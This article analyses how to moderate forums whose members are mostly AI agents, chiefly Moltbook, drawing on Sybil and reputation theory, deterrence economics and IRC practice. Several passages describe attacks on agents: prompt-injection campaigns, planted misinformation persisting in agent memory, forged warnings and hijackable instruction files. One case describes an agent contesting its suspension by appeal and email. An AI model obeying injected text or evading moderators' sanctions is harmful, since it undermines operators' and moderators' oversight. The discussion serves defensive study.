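# Moderating forums where most members are AI agents

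## How an agent forum works and what a moderator can act on

An agent forum is a public discussion site where most accounts belong to AI agents with different owners. An agent here is a program built on a language model that reads, decides and posts without a person approving each step. Its operator is the person or firm that runs it and can change it or switch it off. The largest agent forum is Moltbook, which opened in January 2026 and copies the layout of Reddit. Members post in topic communities called submolts, reply in threads, and vote posts up or down. People can read the site but are officially not allowed to post. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* describes it as a site run by bots that tries to keep humans out, and contrasts this with other platforms' decades of work to exclude bots.

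Spam, fraud and manipulation appeared on Moltbook within days. The usual remedies are rate limits, reputation scores, bans and moderators, which forum administrators developed for people and for the simple bots that worked alongside them on chat networks, Wikipedia and Reddit. Whether these remedies work on agents depends largely on how an agent joins a forum and what makes it post.

### From installation to the first post

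Most Moltbook members run on OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. The operator installs it on a computer, connects it to a language model such as Claude or GPT, and talks to it through an ordinary messaging app. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program loads a handful of plain text files into the model's input at the start of each session. Separate files set the persona, describe the owner, hold long-term memory, and list background tasks. Two agents on the same model differ mainly in these files.

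To join an agent to Moltbook, its operator sends it one line telling it to read and follow an instruction file on the forum's website. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted the file's first version in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. It contained commands for copying the forum's files into the agent's own folder, and then for registering, reading, posting, commenting and founding submolts. The agent registers itself, which takes a single call to Moltbook's server and no proof of identity, according to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026). It receives an API key, a secret string, and any software that sends the string can post as that account.

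The operator then claims the agent by opening a link the agent passes on, confirming an email address, and publishing a post on X declaring ownership. No other step ties the account to a person, and the tie is weak. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, all but eight of them with exactly one agent, and concluded that Moltbook has no bot farms. But in their data, the median X account had no followers, 98.8% still used the default picture, and 71.1% had neither a picture nor a description. These could be newcomers who joined X to claim an agent, but they could equally be throwaway accounts that a much smaller number of people opened in bulk.

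Once an agent has been claimed, OpenClaw's heartbeat timer wakes it at intervals, every 30 minutes by default, and the model works through its list of background tasks. Moltbook's instruction file adds a task to that list, which is to fetch the forum's heartbeat file and follow it. At launch this task applied every four hours, but in early February Moltbook cut the interval to 30 minutes. The heartbeat file is a checklist: the agent looks at the feed, perhaps comments or writes a post, and stops until the next heartbeat. Another file sets out the rules, including the posting limits for new members. Since February, the poster must also solve a maths puzzle before others can see a new post. The puzzle is written in garbled text, which a language model can read much faster than a person can.

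The operator may not notice any of this. Zhang and colleagues explain that OpenClaw hides heartbeat runs from the chat window by default, and when the agent concludes that nothing needs its operator's attention, the program suppresses the closing message too. An agent could break a rule, receive a warning and carry on for weeks without its operator knowing.

### Moltbook's size and its neighbours

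The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026, after directing his OpenClaw agent, Clawd Clawderberg, to build it. Two days later, Willison saw 32,912 agents on the homepage counter. By the fifth day, the site's claimed total was 1.5 million. Between those two counts, Moltbook went offline and reset every API key because of a flaw that 404 Media described in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*. Meta bought the forum on 10 March for an undisclosed sum, and it is still running ten months after launch.

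The forum's count of registered agents mostly reflects how easy registration is. On 6 June the site reported 2,895,874 registered agents, of which operators had claimed 206,839, or about 7%. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected the forum's public record up to 6 October and found 184,909 active accounts, which had produced 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments in 33,324 submolts.

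Posting has slowed. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1.31 million posts in the first 40 days, about 33,000 a day. Subtracting those from the October total leaves roughly 14,000 a day for the following seven months, a slight underestimate because De Marzo and colleagues' crawler missed around 15% of new posts from June onward. Members also come and go quickly. Of the 53,809 agents that had acted at least five times in the first 40 days, 92.7% last acted more than two days before the period ended. Some may have come back after such a short gap, but a ban has little effect on an account that its operator has already abandoned.

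Moltbook has smaller counterparts. In March 2026 Zhang and colleagues listed MoltX and Clawk, modelled on X; 4claw and AgentChan, modelled on 4chan; and MoltOverflow, a question-and-answer site. The list is more than eight months old, so it doesn't show which of them still have members. A newer rival, The Collectives, opened in October, according to ClawBeat's *dont Show HN:made a better Moltbook(Meta) alt. for agents* (2026), a machine-written news item. Yildirim (2026), in *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg wants to connect billions of Muses, Meta's AI agents, "as quickly as possible". One firm would then both supply the agents and run the network, whereas on Moltbook separate parties do this, which is much of what makes moderation there hard.

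### How much of the posting people direct

Moltbook cannot easily enforce its ban on human writers. Anyone with an API key can send text they typed by hand, and a *Wired* journalist did so in the first week by copying the commands meant for agents. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) also described people who appeared to be role-playing as AI. Platformer reported that many of the screenshots that made the site famous were fake. How much of the remaining material came from people is disputed.

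*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) sorted accounts by how regularly they posted. An agent on a timer should post at even intervals, and an agent prompted by a person should post unevenly. The shutdown of 31 January allowed a test of this, because operators had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were ones with uneven timing, compared with 36.9% overall. The paper traced the posts that had made headlines (claims of consciousness, a new religion, manifestos against humanity) overwhelmingly to accounts with strong signs of human prompting.

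Posting rhythm is a good check, but it is a poor guide to the heaviest posters. Zerhoudi and colleagues applied the same kind of statistic to the 100 most active accounts still posting near the end of their crawl, and 99 came out as irregular. These accounts were plainly machines. The busiest had made 58,995 posts and comments at a median interval of 0.012 seconds. A script that posts in bursts looks as irregular as a person, so a count based on rhythm alone would classify some scripts as people.

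Other estimates of human involvement are lower. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimates from posting patterns and profile disclosures that 15–20% of active posters had some human steering. De Marzo and colleagues consider sustained human control of individual posts implausible at this volume of posting, though they grant that nobody can fully verify this. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) records one account with 6,384 posts in 15 days, which is consistent with automation, but the study did not check that all the accounts were non-human.

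Some of the disagreement is about what counts as directing an agent. An operator who never touches a post still writes the files that produce it, which is why *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares the agent to "a programmable persona". *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces one such set of rules, which tells a cautious agent named Sentinel to comment rather than start threads, avoid controversial positions, and disengage if another agent asks for something unusual. An operator could write the opposite rules in a few minutes. A moderator cannot tell from the text of a post whether a person typed it, prompted an agent to write it, or set up the agent weeks earlier, so a rule that treats those cases differently is close to unenforceable.

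### Where a moderator can act

Between the operator's computer and the published post there are six places where someone can intervene.

| Point of action | What a moderator can do there | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Post | Remove it, hide it, or hold it for checking | Other agents may already have read it |
| Account | Slow it down, suspend it or ban it | A new registration takes one call |
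| API key | Revoke it, which cuts off all software using it | The operator can register again and get another |
| Operator | Bar the X account or email address behind the claim | The claim proves control of an X account, not who someone is |
| Instruction file | Change what agents fetch at their next heartbeat | It works only on agents that fetch it and follow it |
| Model supplier | Ask the firm to refuse or cut off a customer | The forum rarely knows which model an agent uses |

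Agents often respond to a post before a human moderator can remove it. Among Moltbook posts that drew any comment, Zerhoudi and colleagues measured a median wait of 55 seconds for the first one, and a tenth of first comments came within six seconds. A moderator who deletes a harmful post after an hour removes it from the record only after agents have read it, so preventing them from reading it requires a check before publication.

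Human forums have no equivalent of the instruction file, which lets managers quickly change their members' habits. The file is also a hazard because, as Willison pointed out, agents that fetch and follow instructions from a website can be directed by whoever controls it, including anyone who breaks into it.

Each submolt on Moltbook also has an owner and moderators, who can pin or feature posts and enforce local norms. Agents can found submolts, so an agent may be in charge of one.

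The company that supplies an agent's model can affect what the agent posts, even if no one on the forum asks it to. Willison quotes a post in which an agent reported that its output went wrong whenever it tried to explain the PlayStation 2's disc protection. Willison attributed this to Anthropic's content filtering. But it is hard for moderators to get a supplier to act. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% of Moltbook agents name their model in their profile, so moderators usually can't tell from the profile which supplier to contact. If an operator runs an open model at home, there is no supplier to complain to.

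Four tools use these points. A rate limit caps how many actions an account, address or operator may take in a given time; Moltbook's first cap on comments, from 31 January, was 100 a day with 20 seconds between them. A cap is an enforced limit if the server refuses extra comments, but only written guidance if it is just an instruction that the agent may or may not follow. Reputation, on Moltbook as on Reddit, means karma, a score computed from other members' votes, which a forum can use to rank members or withhold privileges from newcomers. Sanctions are warnings, suspensions and bans against the agent's account or its operator. An AI moderator is a language model that removes posts, warns or bans, with or without a person reviewing its decisions.

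### Where agents differ from people and from bots

On a human forum, a moderator can count on writing taking effort, most people keeping one or two accounts, and banned members remembering their bans. Older bots could already post without effort, but they follow fixed code. They cannot read a warning, nobody can persuade them, and they behave the same way until a programmer changes them. An agent posts as fast as a bot but, like a person, responds to what it reads.

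Posting takes little effort, and the volume of spam reflects this. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* reports that automated posts minting crypto tokens made up 58% of everything collected in the first twelve days. De Marzo and colleagues found 33,578 posts that spam accounts had flooded with repetitive comments. These were 0.8% of all posts but held about 10 million comments, half of those in the dataset. Their comment counts often stopped at figures such as 505, 1,005 or 1,505, which the researchers attribute to the server's limits rather than to anything on the spammers' side.

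Creating an account is as easy as posting. An agent's identity amounts to a folder of text files and a key, so an operator who copies the folder and registers again has a second member with the same character. Data that the security firm Wiz examined in February tied 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 owners, close to 90 each on average. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many accounts that pass as separate members. This undermines any tool that counts members or votes, and it lets the operator get around per-account limits by adding accounts.

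A banned agent may also not remember the ban. OpenClaw agents keep a memory file, as Zhang and colleagues show, so Zerhoudi and colleagues go too far in describing Moltbook agents as having no persistent memory across sessions. But OpenClaw condenses older conversation when space runs short, and only what the agent or its operator has written down lasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes the forum's second-most-upvoted post at the time, in which an agent writing in Chinese complained of constantly forgetting things and admitted to opening a duplicate account because it had forgotten the first. An agent could evade a ban in the same way without intending to.

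An operator can change the agent behind an account overnight by replacing the persona file or switching to another model, and the account keeps its name and karma. A good record therefore predicts less about an agent than about a person. A bad record may also be out of date, since the operator can correct the fault in an afternoon.

Lastly, agents may obey what they read. In an attack known as prompt injection, a post contains text that an agent takes for an instruction and carries out. *When Agents Talk* found people running such campaigns on Moltbook after getting around its check for agents. Plain falsehoods can do damage too. Zhang and colleagues built a closed replica of Moltbook and planted misinformation about software security, finance and academic references, with no hidden commands in it. The misinformation misled agents within the same session in up to 61% of cases, most of all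 when other members seemed to agree with it. Routine note-taking carried it into long-term memory in up to 91% of cases, and it swayed behaviour in later sessions at rates of up to 76%. A moderator's warning also reaches agents as text through the same channel, and a forged warning could reach them the same way. The experiments used the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. Its developers have since proposed removing uneventful heartbeat runs from the session record, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the risk remains as long as background reading and ordinary conversation share one memory.

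## What theory predicts when accounts cost almost nothing

Around 2000, computer scientists and economists worked out what happens when anyone can sign up again under another name. They had file-sharing networks and auction sites in mind. In their models, a player is whoever controls an account and gains or loses by what it does. On an agent forum, that is the operator, so most of the results apply directly. The older theory of penalties is harder to apply because it matters whether the operator or the agent makes the choice.

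### One party, many accounts

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asks how a computer on a network can tell whether two accounts belong to different parties. His model favours the defender by assuming that every message arrives and that nobody can jam the network or break the encryption. Without a trusted agency, a participant can rely only on its own tests and the word of other participants, and Douceur proves limits on both.

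A useful test sets a task that one party could not do twice at once, such as solving a hard computing puzzle within a time limit. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass it ρ times, so a puzzle easy enough for an old laptop could admit a data centre as thousands of members. The tests must also run simultaneously. Otherwise a single machine can pass as one member, then reuse its processor to pass as the next, and so on indefinitely.

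Vouching fails in a similar way. Suppose a newcomer needs q existing members to vouch for it. Once q dishonest members are inside, they can vouch for any number of fakes. Even one weak attacker can get multiple accounts admitted if honest members run their tests at different times, because it can present a different identity to each group of q members. With 1,000 honest members and q = 10, it can get 100 accounts admitted. Douceur concludes that a large network without a central authority can't rule out such attacks unless its members have nearly equal resources and all run their tests at the same moment, which he considers unrealistic.

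Moltbook's central server doesn't by itself meet the requirement in Douceur's argument, which is an authority that knows each account belongs to a different party. Moltbook checks only that somebody with an X account claimed each agent. Douceur warned about relying on another system to tell parties apart. One storage network of the time identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and a proposed privacy feature in the addressing standard would have removed much of that protection. Moltbook depends on X in the same way, so it can tell operators apart no better than X can, and could get worse at it if X changed its sign-up rules.

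The maths puzzle that Moltbook sets before publishing a post resembles one of Douceur's tests, but it is meant to keep humans out. Each post gets its own puzzle, so one model can solve them in turn for any number of accounts. To test whether accounts are run separately, Moltbook would have to send the puzzle to all of them at the same moment, with a deadline of seconds. But honest agents that wake every half hour would usually miss the deadline.

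*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls certification the only approach that could eliminate the attack, but notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each party gets just one certificate. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive at scale. The certifying authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

### What a fresh start costs everyone else

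A member can also use accounts one after another rather than all at once, misbehaving under one name and returning with a clean record under the next. Reputation researchers call this whitewashing. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) lists it as one of the three main threats to reputation systems, along with Sybil attacks and poor feedback.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models whitewashing as a repeated game. In each round, players are paired at random and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players, so the average player stays for 1/α rounds. Everyone can see the full record of every name, but players can change names freely, and nobody can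 tell a renamed player from a real newcomer.

With permanent names, players can easily sustain cooperation by defecting for one round against anyone who misbehaved in the previous round, and otherwise cooperating. Even if players choose the wrong action with a small probability ε, the average payoff is still at least 1 − 2ε. With free names this strategy fails, because a player can defect for a payoff of 2, then take a new name, and everyone will cooperate with them again.

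Alternatively, everybody could defect forever after any member's first defection. That deters cheating in theory, but in a large population someone defects by mistake in almost every round, and one malicious member could end cooperation for everyone.

Friedman and Resnick's workable solution is to impose dues on newcomers. When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes defects. The defection rate depends on the gain from cheating. A player who cheats gets 2 instead of 1, a gain of 1. A newcomer who meets a defector gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. If turnover is low and mistakes are rare, defecting against newcomers half the time therefore makes them lose 1 on average, which cancels the gain from cheating and returning under a new name.

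The dues also reduce the total payoff, because a cooperating pair produces 2 units between them, while a newcomer and a defector produce only 1. At a rate of one half, each player's arrival reduces the community's payoff by about half a unit. In general, if a fraction α of players is replaced each round, the average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α). The loss is 0.5% with 1% turnover and 11% with 20% turnover. Moltbook has no definite value of α because rounds have no fixed length, but most of its members disappear quickly, which puts its loss towards the high end.

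Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better than distrusting newcomers when the population is large, mistakes are rare but never vanish, and turnover is below 30%. Established members must be enough better off than newcomers that renaming is unattractive, and the most efficient way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to established members. Distrust also does harm that the model doesn't capture. Friedman and Resnick describe an online group for parents of premature babies that exposed an impostor and began checking its members' stories. Some parents stopped posting, and the suspicion put off newcomers.

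Moltbook sets tighter posting limits for new members. These limits are a less efficient form of dues, because the newcomer loses and no established member directly gains. Friedman and Resnick rank such slow starts below direct transfers, but their game leaves out crowding. On a forum full of spam, fewer posts from unknown accounts may benefit everyone else.

Agents create a bigger problem because the game allows each player only one name at a time. An operator can register fifty accounts today, leave them idle through a waiting period and use them all next month. Waiting deters people partly because it is tedious, but an idle agent costs its operator almost nothing. Dues in money or useful work would be a better deterrent, because the operator would owe them for each account.

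Friedman and Resnick find that a single entry fee rarely suits everybody. In their example, a poor player feels the full amount of a fee and a rich player feels a hundredth of it. The fee must be about 100 to cancel a gain of 1 for the rich player, but if players stay for ten rounds, the poor player can earn at most 10 and will never join. A forum could instead require a refundable bond, which a member forfeits for misbehaviour. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees because a bond needs a central authority to judge each case, but a forum with moderators already has one.

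Their preferred remedy is one permanent pseudonym per person in each community. An intermediary checks the applicant's identity, then uses a cryptographic method called a blind signature to sign a new pseudonym without seeing it. The community knows that the member has only one pseudonym there, but the intermediary doesn't learn which one it is. Ford and Strauss likewise argue that bans fail because accounts are disposable, not because they are anonymous. They proposed issuing one persona per person at in-person gatherings. For an agent forum, the agents' operators would have to attend.

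### Why no vote count can be safe

An operator with many accounts can also use them to upvote each other. With 88 accounts, each can get 87 upvotes before anyone else reads its posts. Moltbook's actual karma scores have to be measured, but *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) settled whether a better scoring formula could remove the problem.

In the theory, a community is a network in which points are members and weighted arrows show how much one member trusts another. A reputation function turns this network into scores. An attacker may add points, draw any arrows among them, and divide the trust it already receives between them, but it can't create trust from honest members. Traupman explains that a function is symmetric if relabelling the points leaves every score unchanged, so that only the pattern of trust counts. A plain total of votes is symmetric, and so is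 PageRank, Google's search algorithm.

Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function can stop an attacker from using Sybils to improve its rank, except one that ranks everybody equally, which is useless. For example, an attacker could copy the entire forum, with one fake account for each member and the same votes among the fakes as among the originals. The copy of the top member would then have the same position in its network as the real one, so a symmetric function would have to give them equal scores, and the attacker would tie for first place. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), give a stronger version of the theorem in which a single extra account is enough.

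Asymmetric functions can do better because they start from particular members whom the forum already trusts. One of them, max-flow, scores each member by how much trust can flow to it along the arrows from a trusted starting point. Any trust that reaches a Sybil must first pass through the attacker's existing links, so no Sybil can score higher than the attacker could have. PathRank, another asymmetric function, scores each member by the best single path from the starting point.

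Sources disagree about whether max-flow stops attackers from improving their rank. Loiseau's slides state that it stops them from raising their score but not from improving their rank, and that PathRank prevents both. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) states that max-flow also prevents both. Loiseau's claim better fits how max-flow works, because if part of a rival's trust flows through the attacker, the attacker can cut it off and overtake the rival without raising its own score.

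Stannat and colleagues also identify a weakness that would matter more on a forum. Max-flow limits each Sybil's score but not their combined score. Say a forum lets members post freely once they score 5, and trust worth 10 reaches the attacker. The function calculates each score separately, so a thousand Sybils behind the attacker can each score 10 as well. All of them can then post freely, even though none outranks the attacker.

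In *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008) regard Cheng and Friedman's standard as very strong and aim to limit the damage from manipulation instead. In their model, a walker follows the arrows at random and occasionally restarts elsewhere. A member's score is the chance that the walker reaches them before the next restart. Sybils give no advantage if every restart happens at a fixed set of trusted members. But if each new account automatically receives an equal share of the restarts, enough Sybils can push every honest member's score towards zero. A forum's exposure to Sybils therefore depends on how much standing it automatically gives each account.

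It is hard for an agent forum to choose whom to trust first. An established agent is a risky choice because its operator can replace its instructions overnight. Verified operators would be safer, but verifying them requires the identity checks that Moltbook lacks. Newcomers also are not trusted until someone connected to the trusted group endorses them, which is another form of dues.

### Penalties, and who feels them

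The economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treats an offence as a choice. In the simplest form of his model, a penalty deters when the chance of incurring it, p, multiplied by its size, f, exceeds the gain from the offence, g. If a burst of spam earns $2 and moderators catch half of all offenders, the penalty must be worth more than $4 to deter the next one. Catching people costs much more than raising a fine, so an enforcer might prefer to catch few offenders and punish them heavily.

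That works only if the offender has something to lose. Steven Shavell, an economist of law, analysed the exception in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm with assets of $1 million that risks causing $10 million of damage will act as though the damage were $1 million, because a court can't take more than the firm has. If w is what an offender can lose, the condition for deterrence becomes p × min(f, w) > g. Banning a spammer whose account cost five cents is a five-cent penalty, so the spammer still makes $1.95 even if moderators catch every offender.

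Dues therefore help with deterrence, because a member who has paid money, waited a month or built up a reputation has an account worth keeping, and the threat of removing it has some force. AI moderators could cheaply raise p, the chance of being caught, but p can't exceed 1, so better detection alone won't deter anyone whose account is worthless. Moderators can also reduce g, the gain from breaking the rules. Blocking a post before anyone reads it removes most of that gain, whether or not the author fears a ban.

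In the models the offender who weighs the penalty is also the one who suffers it. With agents, these can come apart.

An operator feels a penalty that takes away money, time or something else they value, but only once they find out about it. That may take weeks because OpenClaw hides background runs. The size of the penalty also depends on whether it targets an account or the operator. Losing one of 88 accounts removes about 1% of an operator's capacity, which they may see as a routine loss, while a ban on the operator removes all 88.

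An agent has no savings to lose, and it can take a penalty into account only if the penalty appears in its input. A rule in the instruction file could put it there before an offence, or a note in the memory file could do so afterwards. Becker's formula doesn't predict how the agent will respond, because that depends on the model's training and its operator's other instructions. The agent might respond to a warning more strongly than any person would, or ignore it because its persona file requires constant posting.

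Sometimes a ban punishes no one, because the operator has lost interest and left the agent running with no one reading its messages. The ban still stops that account from posting, an effect criminologists call incapacitation. It may even last longer than a ban on a determined spammer, because although the abandoned agent could register again with one call, someone would have to claim the new account.

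Heavy penalties are also a poor fit for accidents. An agent may break a rule because of a misread instruction or a bug that its operator can quickly fix. In Friedman and Resnick's game with permanent names, one round of punishment was enough to keep order despite accidents. If a forum could make identities last, short suspensions might therefore deter much of the misbehavior that permanent bans now deter poorly.

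### Caps per account and per operator

Rate limits can work even if nobody fears a penalty, but limiting each account doesn't limit an operator who can open more of them. If each account may take c actions a day, an operator with k accounts may take k × c. The February data tying 1.5 million Moltbook agents to 17,000 owners gives an average of about 88 accounts each, though this is a poor guide to the typical owner. Moltbook's first cap of 100 comments a day per account would let an operator with 88 accounts post some 8,800. The accompanying 20-second gap between comments wouldn't help much either, because the operator could stagger the accounts and post a comment every 0.23 seconds until the daily allowance ran out.

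A cap of 100 comments a day per operator would limit the same person to 100, however many accounts they opened. Across the whole site, the maximum would fall from 150 million comments a day to 1.7 million. Actual traffic is far below both maximums, but the difference between them is the number of extra comments that per-account caps allow from operators with many accounts.

Identifying the operators is harder. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that nearly every X account behind a Moltbook agent had claimed only one agent, so a cap per X account would work almost exactly like a cap per agent. An operator who passes as m different people gets m times the operator cap, so Douceur's problem applies to operators too. An effective cap therefore needs a check that is hard to pass twice, such as an identity document or Friedman and Resnick's one pseudonym per person. The forum would also need a way to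 accommodate a firm with good reasons to run hundreds of agents.

If each additional identity costs r and each is capped at c actions a day, an operator pays r for every extra c actions of daily capacity. With a cap of 100 comments and identities at $1 each, capacity for 8,800 comments a day costs $88, paid once. At $20 each, it costs $1,760. Halving the cap doubles the number of identities a spammer needs, but it also halves what an honest member with one account can post. Raising the price of identities spares established members but may exclude newcomers who can't afford it.

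### Predictions to check

Several predictions follow, and the records of older forums, measurements of Moltbook and experiments can test them.

- **Caps:** When a forum tightens a per-account cap, operators with one account should post less. Determined spammers should spread the same volume over more accounts. If total spam falls and stays down without such a spread, accounts are more expensive to run than the theory assumes.
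- **Newcomers:** Forums with free names should end up treating new accounts worse than old ones, even if they began with open doors. Waiting periods should lose their effect as operators learn to keep spare accounts ready.
- **Reputation:** Simple vote totals should be easy for operators with many accounts to inflate. Scores that start from trusted members should resist this better, although a fixed threshold may still let many mediocre Sybils through.
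- **Sanctions:** Account bans should do little against operators who profit from breaking rules and can cheaply replace what they lose. They should work better on neglected agents. Sanctions on operators should deter more, but only where a new operator identity is hard to get.
- **AI moderators:** Faster detection should help mainly by stopping posts before other agents read them. Where accounts remain disposable, it should have little effect on how often operators try again.
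- **Warnings:** A warning can't influence an agent's decision unless it reaches the model's input before that decision. How strongly the agent responds is an open question for experiments, since none of these theories predicts it.

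## The record of IRC: flood limits, host bans and rules for bots

Internet Relay Chat (IRC) is a live text chat system in which people connect to one of several linked servers and talk in named channels. It dates from the late 1980s, and volunteers still run many separate IRC networks.

*Internet Relay Chat Protocol* (Oikarinen and Reed, 1993) defines a client as anything that connects to a server and isn't itself a server, so programs could join on the same terms as people. Each client needed only a nickname that nobody else was using. IRC administrators therefore dealt with disposable identities and automated members decades before Moltbook did, and their experience is an early check on the theory. A channel's moderators, called channel operators, can eject anyone from the channel without giving a reason. Network staff can disconnect a client from the whole network.

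### What flood control stops

A program can send messages faster than a network can easily pass them on. To limit this, the server in Oikarinen and Reed's specification keeps a timer for each client. If the timer is behind the clock, the server sets it to the current time. Each message then moves the timer forward two seconds, and once it is ten seconds ahead, the server stops reading from that client until the clock catches up.

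If a client that has been silent sends twenty messages at once, the server reads five immediately, which puts the timer ten seconds ahead. It reads the other fifteen at about one every two seconds, so the last gets through after roughly half a minute. Because the server enforces the limit by delaying messages, a program that floods it mostly slows itself down, while someone who pastes a few lines of text notices no delay.

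IRC's flood limit barely restrains volume, though. At a long-run rate of one message every two seconds, a client can send 43,200 messages a day, which is 432 times Moltbook's first cap of 100 comments. It could match the 58,995 posts and comments of Moltbook's busiest account in 33 hours.

IRC's flood limit protects servers, but people had to judge whether a member was posting too much. Channels are live, so a member who posts constantly annoys everyone present, and a moderator removes them. On a forum where nobody is watching, the same limit would slow a spammer's bursts but wouldn't remove the spam.

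Libera.Chat, a network for open-source projects, had about 150,000 registered users at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* still gives the usual limit as one message every two seconds. A channel's moderators can give a noisy bot "voice", a status that keeps it from setting off additional flood measures but doesn't lift the basic limit. On another network, EsperNet, a bot with voice also gets a slightly higher limit.

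How freely a bot can talk therefore depends partly on whether a moderator has vouched for it, and not on votes. Vouching applies to only one channel, so a careless moderator can do little harm elsewhere. Moltbook could let submolt moderators raise limits in the same way. A spammer's agent could found a submolt and vouch for its companions, but the higher limits would apply only there.

### The NOTICE rule

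Two bots that reply to every message they receive can answer each other forever, and flood control can't stop them if each sends no more than one message every two seconds.

Oikarinen and Reed's specification deals with this by providing two message types. Ordinary messages use the PRIVMSG command. A second command, NOTICE, also delivers text, but no program may reply to it automatically. A bot that sends its answers as notices can't get into a loop with another bot that follows the rule. Servers must follow it too, and may not return even an error message. The specification mentions clients controlled by "an AI or other interactive program", so Oikarinen and Reed already had something like agents in mind.

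A server can't tell whether a reply came from a person or a program, so for clients the rule is a convention. It works well for older bots because a programmer writes it into the code once and it then applies to every reply. A language model that knew the rule only from its instructions would have to apply it each time it replied, and text in a post might lead it to break the rule.

Copying the rule would also silence an agent forum, where nearly all replies are automatic. A forum needs to let agents talk while ensuring that each exchange ends. The server could enforce this by, for example, refusing an eleventh consecutive reply between the same two accounts until a third member joins in. Alternatively, it could give each thread a counter that falls by one with every automatic reply and block further ones when it reaches zero, much as internet packets carry a limit on how many times routers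 may forward them.

Daily caps don't stop two agents from replying to each other indefinitely. If both wake every 30 minutes and reply once each time, each would write 48 comments a day, less than half of Moltbook's first daily cap, and they could continue for months. A limit on consecutive replies would catch accidental loops like this, but it wouldn't stop an operator who deliberately adds a third account to reset the count.

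Loops also cost money when the operator pays for each use of a model. *Agents of Chaos* reports waste of this general kind. Twenty AI researchers interacted with live agents for two weeks and observed uncontrolled resource consumption and denial-of-service conditions.

### Takeovers and channel bots

Bots became moderators on IRC partly because of a weakness in how channels worked. Under the 1993 specification, whoever creates a channel becomes its moderator, and the channel disappears when the last client leaves. Links between servers sometimes broke, splitting the network in two. An attacker could wait for a split that left a channel empty on one side, recreate it there and become its moderator. When the halves reconnected, the servers merged the channel's members and moderators, so the attacker remained a moderator and could throw everyone else out.

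Channel regulars responded by running bots that stayed in the channel permanently. The best known is Eggdrop, released in 1993, which recognises trusted members, gives them moderator powers and ejects people who flood the channel. Attackers also used bots, and these takeover wars became contests between programs. EsperNet's rules still list Eggdrop as the typical channel-management bot.

Many networks later dealt with the underlying problem by keeping a central record of who owned each channel. On Libera.Chat, a service called ChanServ keeps this record, so owners no longer lose a channel because they were offline. Moltbook's server already records who owns each submolt, which prevents this attack but doesn't stop an intruder who steals the owner's API key.

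### Bans by address and how people evade them

Early IRC had no accounts to ban, but servers recorded which computer each client connected from, so moderators could ban a network address or a range of addresses. Networks also limit how many clients can connect from one address. HybridIRC allows five, including "friendly bots".

This is a rough way to limit operators without learning who they are. An operator with 88 agents on a home computer would need 18 addresses to connect them all to HybridIRC at once. Banning the home address would also stop all of them. Web forums would have to count differently, because an IRC client stays connected while an agent may contact the forum for only a few seconds. They could count how many accounts use an address over a day or week.

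But addresses are easy to change. Someone can restart a router, use a different connection or go through a proxy, a machine that passes traffic on under its own address. HybridIRC bans open proxies, including the anonymity network Tor, and treats using one as evasion. Snoonet's *Terms of Service* provides for automatic proxy scans and restrictions on some internet providers, and lets staff report ban evaders to their provider.

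Libera.Chat checks connections against DroneBL, a shared list of IP addresses that have been used for automated abuse. Internet providers reassign addresses, so an outdated entry can block someone who has done nothing wrong. Anyone affected can ask for the address to be removed from the list.

Where blocking an address range would hurt too many innocent people, Libera.Chat can require everyone in it to log in. New users in that range may first have to register through another connection. Some channels also silence anyone without an account, and Libera.Chat explains that "most botnets and disruptive people do not make accounts". In May 2026, its members decided that staff could load another tool, quarantine, which stops selected users from talking to anyone but staff and network services until they log in.

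These measures fit the prediction that places where names are free end up treating newcomers worse. They also suggest that small obstacles can have more effect than the theory implies, since registration is free but, in Libera.Chat's experience, still puts off most troublemakers.

Agents may be harder to deter. jaz (2026) described an agent that tried to create an account on Toot Wales, a server on the social network Mastodon. After a moderator suspended it, the agent filed an appeal and emailed the help line. One case can't show how common this is, but an agent that can file an appeal can probably fill in a registration form.

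Libera.Chat also has a rule that should make it harder to stockpile accounts. Under its *Network policies*, accounts expire after 20 weeks without use, or after two weeks if their owners used them for less than two hours after creating them. People forget to keep spare accounts active, but an agent with a timer could log in to each of them on schedule.

Address bans work worst when many people share one connection. Libera.Chat has this problem with bridges, which relay conversations from other chat systems. It asks bridges from one such system, XMPP, to show each user's identifier so that moderators can ban one person instead of the whole bridge. A forum would need similar identifiers from firms that host agents for many customers, and would have to trust those firms to label customers honestly.

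### Automatic enforcement

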